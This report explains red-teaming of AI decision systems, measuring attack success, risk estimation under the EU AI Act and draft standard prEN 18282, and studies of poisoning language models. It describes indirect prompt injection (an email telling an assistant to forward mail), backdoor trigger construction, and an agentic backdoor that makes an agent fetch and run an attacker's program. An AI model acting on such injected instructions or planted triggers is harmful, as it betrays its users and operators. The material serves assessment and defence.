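# Simulated attack tests of AI systems: data poisoning, manipulated decisions and the likelihood of attack

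## What a simulated attack on an AI system can and cannot show

Banks, employers, hospitals and border agencies use AI decision systems, which use a trained model to score, classify, recommend or act on a case. Some people whose cases go through these systems want a particular answer badly enough to tamper with the system. In a simulated attack, assessors act as these people and try to make the system fail, under stated assumptions. Practitioners usually call this red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computing in the 1980s, when it used red teams to probe classified systems.

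Developers use the results of simulated attacks to find and fix weaknesses. A regulator, or a bank considering buying the system, usually also wants to know what will happen once the system is in use. A simulated attack gives evidence of exploitability, which is how readily someone can use a weakness. To estimate likelihood, which is the chance that somebody attempts the attack and succeeds within a stated period, the assessor needs facts from outside the test.

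### Where an attacker can interfere

A lender might use a model to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The model's developers collect past applications and label each one as repaid or defaulted. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions come close to the labels. During deployment, the lender feeds in new applications and acts on the predictions. Large language models, which generate text, go through a longer version of the same process. Developers train them on huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and then adjust them on smaller, more carefully chosen sets. Often a different company then builds the model into a product, adds its own written instructions and connects it to documents, web pages or other software.

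*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. During training, an attacker may control some of the data, the labels, the parameters or the program code. After training, the attacker manipulates the inputs and anything else the model reads.

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from to change how it later behaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. They could attempt this because Google kept updating the filter on newly received mail. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training, and the incidents they list all involve systems that kept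 learning after release.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. For example, an attacker might target a face recognition door lock by adding photographs of people in a certain pair of sunglasses to its training set, all labelled as one authorised employee. The model learns to connect the sunglasses with that employee, so the door opens for anyone who wears them, but the lock still works correctly for everyone else. Researchers have poisoned face recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Backdoors usually come from poisoned data, but they can also come from the training code or a ready-made model from a supplier.

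In an adversarial input attack, also called evasion, the attacker crafts an input that makes the model err while it is in use, without altering its training. In the standard example, black and white stickers on a road sign lead an image classifier to mistake it for a different sign, although a driver still recognises it.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in documents, web pages or messages that a language model reads while doing a task. For example, if an assistant sorts a user's email, an attacker can send the user a message that tells the assistant to forward certain emails to the attacker's inbox. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attack often harms the user, who has done nothing unusual.

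The list could be much longer. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from the Japanese government's AI safety institute (AISI Japan), lists twelve types of attack, including ways to copy a model or extract its training data by asking it questions. It leaves out ordinary break-ins, even when someone steals an AI model through a faulty network device. For a regulator of lending, hiring or policing, the main worry is decision manipulation, in which an attacker uses poisoning, adversarial input or injected instructions to get the decision they want from the system.

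### The threat model

Before a test begins, assessors write a threat model, which states the goal, access, knowledge and resources of the attacker they will imitate. Vassilev and colleagues classify goals by whether the attacker wants to damage the system's availability, the integrity of its outputs or the privacy of its data. A fraudulent borrower, for example, attacks integrity. For generative systems they add misuse, where the attacker wants the model to produce something its owner has forbidden. An attacker's access might include the ability to change the training data, or only to fill in a form. Resources cover time, money, computing power and the number of tries, and they alone can determine whether an attack is practical. A method that needs hundreds of trial applications is of little use against a lender that accepts three a year from each person.

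The attacker's knowledge of the model makes the largest technical difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design, parameters and training data, and can use them to calculate how small changes to an input shift the output, step by step, until the model gives a wrong answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. Some black-box methods estimate the same calculation from many queries, though recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000. Others train a substitute model, develop an attack with full knowledge of it, and use that attack on the real target. This works surprisingly often because different models learn similar boundaries between categories. Keeping a model secret therefore slows attackers down but gives little assurance. Many attacks are gray-box, meaning that the attacker has partial knowledge. For example, a former employee may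 know which fields on the loan form the model uses but not how it weighs them.

Testers use white-box access to find the worst case, although few real attackers have it. It also lets them use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to beat. Vassilev and colleagues report that a single research team used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defences. Testing a defence only against well-known attacks makes it look stronger than it is.

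A simulated attack can also understate the risk by missing methods that real attackers use. When researchers examined images that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had trouble classifying, they found that the attackers had cropped, masked and blurred pictures rather than using the mathematical methods common in the research literature. A team of specialists with full access to a system may overstate what an ordinary fraudster can do and still overlook simple methods such as blurring a logo.

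### Accuracy tests and penetration tests

An ordinary accuracy test runs the model on cases held back from training and counts the right answers, which measures average performance on cases that resemble past ones. In a simulated attack, someone looking for errors picks the cases. A loan model could be right on 98% of ordinary applications and wrong on every application built to fool it, and the accuracy test would not reveal the weakness. A well-made backdoor is an extreme example because its trigger is absent from normal test data, so the model scores as well as one without a backdoor.

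Improving a system's accuracy on normal cases does not reliably improve its resistance to attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, systems tuned for accuracy alone tend to resist attack poorly. They also report that adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled attack examples to the training data, usually reduces accuracy on normal cases somewhat. An assessor who asks for only one of the two measurements can miss a drop in the other.

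A simulated attack on an AI system more closely resembles a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into a company's software or network. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. Conventional security flaws tend to come from specific mistakes, such as a badly configured access control, and a small code change often removes them. A few, such as the Spectre weakness in modern processors, are much harder to fix. A model's failures arise from its training in ways that even its developers struggle to predict or explain, and many have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial inputs to image classifiers for more than a decade with little progress. The owner of conventional software can therefore often fix what a penetration test finds and have the testers confirm it, while the owner of a model may only be able to make the attack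 rarer or more expensive.

Even so, testing the model by itself is not enough, because attackers go for the weakest part of a system. A loan model may resist every crafted application, but someone with a stolen password could still edit the decision afterwards. Sinha and colleagues examined which stages of an attack are covered in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning for or exploiting weaknesses in the surrounding software. None of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component. Some specialists want separate institutions for AI flaws because they consider the technology too different. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, leans the other way. Its *AI Red Teaming* treats the practice as one part of the testing and validation that software engineers have done for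 more than forty years.

### The attack success rate

A simulated attack usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated rule for what counts as an attempt and as success. If assessors submit 400 manipulated applications and the system approves 20 that it should have refused, the rate is 5%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate is an estimate, like a survival rate in a drug trial, and means little until the testers say what it estimates. The rate depends on which attacks the testers sampled, who or what judged success, and how they counted attempts, since allowing several tries at each goal produces a higher rate than allowing one.

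The judge matters more than one might expect. With text, success is often a matter of opinion, and testers hand the judging to another AI model. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and mistakes a share FPR of the failures for successes, the test will on average report

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems against which half of all attacks succeed, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The reported success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge makes different errors on each. On the first, it recognises 76% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed ones as successes. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. A buyer would wrongly conclude that the first system is safer.

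A simulated attack can also be a poor test because the request it uses is harmless. The same team reread 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a language model past its restrictions. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it breaks no sensible rule, but an answer counted as a successful attack in the earlier study.

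Loan decisions are easier to judge, provided the assessors know what the right decision was, but a small sample can still mislead them. Suppose they try 60 manipulated applications and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 5%, and the attempts were independent, they would still see no successes about one time in twenty (0.95 to the power of 60 is 0.046). The true rate could therefore be higher than a lender might accept, even though every attempt in the test failed.

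A successful simulated attack proves more than a failed one. If one manipulated application gets through, the weakness exists, however the test cases were sampled. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". Sixty failed attempts provide evidence only about the methods they used. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could do, and that a result can go out of date when someone invents a new attack. A few techniques provide stronger evidence of security. Randomized smoothing, for instance, bases the model's answer on many noisy copies of an input and mathematically guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter that answer. The guarantee holds only for some inputs and does not cover larger changes.

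### From a success rate to a risk

A success rate, however well measured, is one factor in a product. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the frequency with which someone sets off a harmful chain of events, times the probability that the whole chain runs to its end, times the harm that results. The EU AI Act likewise defines risk by the probability and the severity of harm. For an AI decision system it helps to divide the chain in two, because the model is seldom the last safeguard:

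expected harm per year = attempts per year × success rate × share that later checks miss × harm per case

A hypothetical lender receives 200 manipulated loan applications a year. The model wrongly approves 5% of them, or 10. Later checks, such as a phone call to the applicant's employer, catch 40% of those, or 4. That leaves 6 wrong approvals a year. If each costs the lender $10,000, the expected loss is $60,000 a year.

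A simulated attack on the model measures only the 5% success rate, and only for the attacks that the assessors tried. The number of manipulated applications (200) has to come from fraud records, the share that later checks catch (40%) from a test or audit of those checks, and the loss ($10,000) from the accounts. If there were 2,000 manipulated applications instead of 200, the same test result would mean 60 wrong approvals instead of 6.

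The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology* defines vulnerability as the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event. Security analysts widely use FAIR to put figures on information risk. For the invented lender, this probability is 6 in 200, or 3%, because it accounts for the later checks as well as the model. Using the 5% instead in a formula based on this definition overstates the loss by two thirds.

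The 40% has to be the share that the phone call catches among manipulated applications that have already got past the model. These may be the best forgeries. If the call exposes 40% of all manipulated applications but only 10% of those that got past the model, 9 wrong approvals remain instead of 6.

The factors also influence one another. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) breaks the number of attempts down into how often attackers come into contact with the target and how likely they are to act. A visibly hard target can deter attackers, which Vassilev and colleagues count among the benefits of testing before release. Once a working trick circulates, it will attract more of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study to the risk methodology, makes a related distinction for cyberattacks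 in which criminals use AI, separating a rise in the success of each attack from a rise in the number of attacks. For example, a cheap tool for forging payslips could multiply the 200 attempts without changing the 5% success rate.

Most of these figures are uncertain, so a single answer such as 6 is too precise. If the number of attempts could be between 100 and 400 and the success rate between 2% and 10%, with the later checks unchanged, the result ranges from about 1 to 24 wrong approvals a year. Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for a range and a best guess for each factor, then running many simulated draws to get a spread of outcomes. They use experts because records of real harm from AI systems are still scarce.

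Where records of real attacks exist, they have gaps that laboratory tests cannot fill. ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, many by people seeking unemployment benefits who wore masks or used deepfakes. A simulated attack cannot produce such a count of real attempts, but the count includes only those that ID.me noticed.

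## The EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes resistance to attack a legal condition for selling AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit assessment, education, policing and border control. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The employer, bank or agency that uses the system is the deployer.

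### What the law requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their lives. Its fourth paragraph deals with errors and faults that arise without an attacker. The fifth deals with outsiders who exploit a weakness to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page names five problems:

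- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning manipulation of ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract private data or the model itself
- model flaws

The provider must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these kinds of attack. Prompt injection is not on the list, but the third item probably covers it, because a hidden instruction in a document is an input designed to make the model make a mistake.

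Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires providers to state accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, but does not require them to state how well a system resists attack. An employer comparing two hiring systems could therefore see how often each is right on ordinary applications, but not how often each fails on manipulated ones. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and is intended to help people writing standards and benchmarks.

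The security measures must suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks". Article 9 requires the provider to assess those risks through a risk management process that runs for the whole life of the system. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them, takes measures against them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Once the system is in use, the provider must reassess the risks using monitoring data.

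Article 9 also requires testing before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider sets in advance. An attack success rate suits this requirement well. A lender's supplier could decide, for example, that the system may approve no more than 2% of manipulated loan applications. The provider still needs a separate estimate of how often attacks will occur.

### Who checks, and from when

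For most Annex III uses, including hiring and credit, the provider checks its own compliance through a procedure the Act calls internal control (European Commission, *Article 43*). The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks that its development process matches the documentation (*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the legal text). No notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority, takes part.

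Biometric systems such as face recognition are subject to a stricter rule. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also runs a testing business, their providers may use internal control if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications. Otherwise a notified body has to assess the system. Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, but only if it has also applied standards or specifications covering the AI Act's requirements. For these products and for biometrics, whether an outsider examines the attack tests can therefore depend on whether a cybersecurity standard exists. No outsider examines a hiring system's attack tests before sale, with or without a standard.

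After an AI system is sold, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce discrimination law, can request the system's documentation through these authorities.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is a July 2026 amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The legislators said they postponed the requirements because standards were late and national authorities had been appointed late. The National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the Annex III uses.

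Many systems already on the market will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hiring system sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years, while methods for attacking it would keep improving.

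The amendment also repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components. A high-risk AI system that falls under that law and meets its conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A recital limits this to the requirements covered by the manufacturer's declaration of conformity under that law. An assessor who receives such a declaration should therefore check whether it names poisoning and adversarial inputs.

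### From circumstances to tests

"Appropriate" is hard to test against, so the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to specify the details. Their draft standard on attacks, *prEN 18282*, went out for public comment in May 2026. Providers do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but if they do and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

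The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI. It leaves ordinary security, such as protecting passwords and servers, to other standards. This makes the document manageable, but it keeps the separation between the two that Sinha and colleagues found in the research literature. A provider could follow prEN 18282 carefully and still leave the surrounding software untested.

Clauses 6 to 11 form a sequence. The provider first determines the circumstances: what the system is for, which assets need protection, and how and where it operates. It then identifies the system's vulnerabilities, followed by the threats that could exploit them. The provider uses these to determine which risks are relevant and which it can accept, and feeds the result into the wider risk management that Article 9 requires. It then selects measures and tests them. Clause 12 covers how to document each step. A companion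 draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers the wider process and also went out for comment in May.

Clause 10, on measures, closely follows the wording of Article 15(5). It covers data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, with separate headings under each for preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling. According to the introduction, if a technique is not reasonably attainable for a particular system, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the documentation. The introduction also states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risk and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack.

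Clause 11, on verification and testing, has these headings:

- general requirements
- life cycle triggers
- types of cybersecurity testing
- poisoning resistance testing
- adversarial testing, subdivided into general requirements, identification of relevant attacks, test design and execution, and attacker knowledge assumptions
- confidentiality testing
- model or algorithm exploitation testing
- composite and red-team testing
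- acceptance criteria

The assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and the acceptance criterion matter especially to a regulator reading a test report. The regulator cannot interpret an attack's success rate without knowing what the attacker was assumed to know. The acceptance criterion, the result a system must reach to pass, is most useful when the provider sets it before seeing any results.

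The page numbers in the CEN and CENELEC contents list give some idea of the draft's balance. Measures run from page 24 to page 35, while the clause on determining relevant risks, where probability would be covered, starts on page 23 and ends on page 24. Exploitation testing, red-team testing, acceptance criteria and clause 12 all begin on page 39. The acceptance criteria therefore take up less than a page, which leaves little room for separate pass marks for face recognition, hiring and medical systems. Prompt injection has no test heading of its own, although the draft defines its direct and indirect forms and has a short sub-clause on threats to generative AI.

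The draft, prEN 18282, is not yet a standard. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments on it until 15 July. A Luxembourg government data sheet from July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists it as under development, while the standard on quality management had already been published. The catalogue entry for the draft gives submission for comment as its current stage and 12 January 2027 as its publication date, but does not report any result of the consultation.

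CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure for AI standards that lets them skip the final formal vote if national members approve the draft at the comment stage. Reviewers' comments then go into the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, any faults that reviewers found in its definitions could remain in the first edition.

After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it against the Act before citing it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If CEN and CENELEC keep to the January date, the Commission will have less than eleven months for this review before the Annex III requirements apply.

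### A published standard with fewer details

Another European standard on AI security is already available. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as EN 304 223 in December 2025. It covers AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. The standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation behind it, and following the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

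The ETSI document goes further than Article 15 on who must test. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers shall ensure that every model or system they release has been security tested, and operators, who are usually "deployers" under the AI Act, shall test it again before use. Anyone who builds on a released model shall also rerun its evaluations instead of relying on the supplier's results. An employer's own test could reveal problems that the supplier's test missed, for instance because the employer has connected the hiring system to its email.

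The standard recommends, but does not require, using independent testers and repeating the security tests after a major update. Threat modelling, in which the organisation works out who might attack and how, should address attacks such as poisoning. The standard does not specify which attack methods to test, how much the attacker knows or what counts as a pass, so a company could meet the testing requirement with an easy test. ETSI has, however, published separate guidance on assessing conformance.

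The two documents also treat risk differently. ETSI lets operators choose controls based partly on their cost and the organisation's own tolerance for risk. Under the AI Act, the relevant risks are those to people's health, safety and rights. A bank might accept the loss from a few fraudulent loans, but a rejected job applicant has no say in how much risk the employer tolerates.

### Three definitions

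The definitions in prEN 18282 affect what a provider has to estimate and test. Three of them could cause trouble.

In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The draft standard repeats this definition and adds one for cybersecurity risk, which combines the probability of an *incident* with the size of the loss or disruption. The two probabilities differ because the draft counts an event as an incident even if it only has the potential to compromise the system. A manipulated application that a clerk later catches could therefore be an incident without harming anyone. A note to the second definition also refers to harm to "an organization", while the Act protects individuals. A provider who uses only the second definition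 could record the damage to its client and leave out the harm to an applicant who missed out on a job.

Neither definition obliges the provider to give a number. The draft treats "likelihood" and "probability" as the same term and, following an international standard on risk management, allows it to be determined objectively or subjectively and expressed in words or figures, so "low" is acceptable. There is a case for allowing words, because records of attacks are scarce and a figure such as 0.7% can suggest knowledge that nobody has. The US regulator of medical devices avoids this problem by rejecting probability estimates for security risks. But if two providers with the same evidence write "low" and "medium", a regulator cannot tell whether they disagree about the facts or only about the words. A provider who writes "low" should at least state what range the word covers and the basis for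 the judgement.

In the research literature, **data poisoning** usually means tampering with training data. Article 15(5) and ETSI use the term this way. The definition in prEN 18282 also covers "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes". Inference means running the finished model on a case. Retrieval means looking up documents and adding them to the model's input, as when a hiring assistant consults a company's job descriptions before scoring a CV.

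The wider definition is useful because someone who edits those job descriptions can change every later ranking without touching the training data, and a provider who tested only the training data would miss the change. But the draft also counts whatever users submit as inference data. Under a literal reading, a single manipulated CV would then be data poisoning, and one containing hidden instructions would also be an indirect prompt injection.

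A provider can fix a tampered document in a retrieval store by deleting it, but may have to retrain the model if the training data was poisoned. A provider might also report that it has passed poisoning resistance tests after testing only its document store. Assessors should ask whether the testers tampered with the training set, the retrieved documents or the individual input. Elsewhere in this report, "data poisoning" refers only to tampering with training data.

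The draft defines an **adversarial example** as an input with "a small perturbation" compared to a typical or expected one, which leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The idea comes from image recognition, where it works well. If testers change a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, the right answer stays the same, so any new answer from the model is an error. Testers can also measure the size of the change and report how large a change a system withstands.

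Many real manipulations, such as the cropped web-page images and the face masks in the previous section, are not small. An applicant may invent an entire job. It is also unclear what "small" means for text, since adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning. Article 15(5) is not limited to small changes and covers any input designed to make the model err.

The draft partly makes up for this by defining model evasion separately, as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, whatever the size of the change. The heading for measures mentions both terms, but the heading for tests is "adversarial testing", and a note to the definition says that adversarial attacks rely on adversarial examples. A provider who read the note literally could test only small changes and consider its testing complete. CEN and CENELEC could remove the doubt by dropping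 the word "small" or by naming evasion in the test heading.

### A CV-ranking system

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The software reads 40,000 CVs a year for 200 vacancies, and recruiters look only at the top 20 for each vacancy. The table follows the order of prEN 18282, and its answers for this example are invented.

| Step | What the provider might record |
|---|---|
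| Circumstances | Applicants upload their own files, and a high rank is worth a lot to them. |
| Vulnerabilities | The software reads text that is invisible on the page. The provider retrains the model each quarter on recruiters' decisions. |
| Threats | Applicants hide instructions or copy phrases from the job advert. A dishonest recruiter marks weak candidates as good ones. |
| Relevant risks | A manipulated CV takes the place of a better-qualified applicant. |
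| Measures | Compare the extracted text with the visible page, send mismatches to a person, and keep an earlier version of the model. |
| Tests | Manipulate 500 CVs that rank outside the top 20 and count how many get in. To pass, no more than 5% may succeed. |

The threats in the table raise a legal question, because Article 15(5) concerns "unauthorised third parties" and applicants have permission to submit CVs. The sensible reading is that they have no permission to alter the ranking by exploiting a flaw. Copying phrases from the advert is harder to classify, because career advisers recommend it. Before testing, the provider has to decide when tailoring a CV becomes manipulation, since the attack success rate it measures will depend on that decision.

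In the test, 15 of the 500 manipulated CVs (3%) reach the top 20. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate for these methods is probably between 1.8% and 4.9%, so the system narrowly passes. This test does not simulate the dishonest recruiter, who is also listed in the table. That threat needs a separate test in which the assessors tamper with the training decisions and retrain the model.

For its risk assessment, the provider now needs the probability that an applicant will manipulate a CV. If one applicant in 200 manipulates a CV, there are 200 attempts a year and about 6 succeed. If one in ten does, there are 4,000 attempts and about 120 succeed.

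The provider also has to choose a unit. The probability that at least one manipulated CV succeeds during a year is over 99% in both cases, so the two look equally risky. Per vacancy, the probabilities are about 3% and 45%, if the successes are spread randomly across vacancies. The draft also allows the provider to give a frequency over a stated period, and "6 a year" or "120 a year" would be much more informative to a regulator than "almost certain".

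Before launch the provider has no records of its own. It could use experience with similar products, surveys of applicants, or a range from experts of the kind that Murray and colleagues collect. After launch it could use its own check for hidden text. Suppose the check flags 120 of the first 10,000 CVs, or 1.2%. In earlier tests it caught 60% of CVs with hidden text and wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest ones. If *p* is the true share with hidden text, then

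0.012 = 0.60 × *p* + 0.005 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 1.2%, or about 470 CVs a year. At a success rate of 3%, some 14 of them would reach the top 20. Here the simulated attack helps to estimate frequency, because it supplies the 60%. The answer is fragile, though. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of honest CVs instead of 0.5%, the same 120 flags would imply only about 140 manipulated CVs a year. It also leaves out applicants who copied phrases from the advert or invented a job, since a check for hidden text cannot find them.

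If the CVs are stored on the employers' computers, the provider needs its clients to share the counts. The European Union's amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. If that template included a line for suspected manipulation attempts and the number of cases checked, providers of similar systems could compare their figures. Until such figures exist, the provider of a hiring system itself estimates the probability of an attack, chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and judges the result.

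## Poisoning the training data of a language model

To test how well a language model resists data poisoning, assessors have to train it on data they have tampered with. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that comes mostly from the public web. The second stage, fine-tuning, uses smaller, chosen sets of examples. Anyone who can publish on the web might get text into the pre-training data, but tampering with the fine-tuning data usually requires access to the developer or one of its contractors.

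The draft standard prEN 18282 has a heading for poisoning resistance testing, so a provider who follows it must decide how much poisoned data to test with. Researchers used to state this amount as a percentage of the training data, but experiments since 2025 suggest that a percentage is usually the wrong measure for backdoors.

### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a computing budget efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each training set and trained three models for every combination,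 72 in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary public text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The team measured success by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict token by token. Random text has higher perplexity than fluent text. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by that point the text was visibly incoherent. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The models still wrote coherently when the trigger was absent.

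### Number or share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows this total as a share of each model's training data, along with the number of documents an assessor would need to poison 0.1% of that data, a level used in earlier experiments.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
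| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the share falls by a factor of about 22 while the attack works equally well.

A test that fixes the percentage of poisoned training data can mislead in two ways. Suppose an assessor finds that 250 documents poison the 600-million-parameter model, records their share of the data, 0.0035%, as the danger level and applies it to the 13-billion-parameter model. That share of the larger model's 260 billion tokens is about 5,400 documents, so the assessor overestimates the number of documents an attacker needs by a factor of 22. Or suppose the assessor wants to know whether 0.00016% is safe and tests it on the small model to save money. That share is only 12 documents,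 so the attack fails and the assessor clears a percentage that is enough to poison the large model.

Souly and colleagues checked the pattern in experiments that needed less computing power. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many the model had been trained on. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for the same behaviour, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when the team packed many of them into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters.

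For one kind of attack, the percentage is still the right unit. An attacker may want to make a model worse at everything, without any trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the pre-training data and measured how much perplexity rose on clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

relative rise in perplexity ≈ C × (share of poison)^a

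Here C and a are constants fitted to the experiments. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2 to the power of a, regardless of the number of documents. Both constants changed with model size and training length, so an assessor cannot measure them once on a small model and reuse them. The assessor therefore has to define the attacker's goal in the threat model before choosing the amount of poison.

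### From gibberish to a chosen action

An employer would soon notice if a hiring assistant produced gibberish. A backdoor that makes it recommend a particular candidate is much more worrying, but Souly and colleagues did not test anything like it in their pre-training experiments. In fine-tuning, they did plant a behaviour more useful to an attacker, where a trigger made Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

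The same team also ran a small check of whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive later training, and it mostly did not. After they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the trigger almost stopped working. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. The test favoured the defence, however, because the team trained against the specific behaviour they had planted, which a developer unaware of the backdoor could not do.

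Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied both questions. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poison. They then gave each model three rounds of clean training to turn it into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The poison was designed to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when it read a trigger. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would already be present on that company's machines.

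The backdoor survived, and with the file-path trigger the 4-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest. The largest model issued the command in 50.9% of single attempts. The rare-string trigger worked far less often, on 10.5% of prompts within 32 attempts and in 1.8% of single attempts. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well on ordinary tests as unpoisoned models.

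The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated a conversation in which an assistant obeys the trigger, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, like a technical note. The prose documents produced the 92.7%, and the conversations only 3.2%. A tester who tried only the conversations, the more obvious method, would have reported that the model resisted the attack well.

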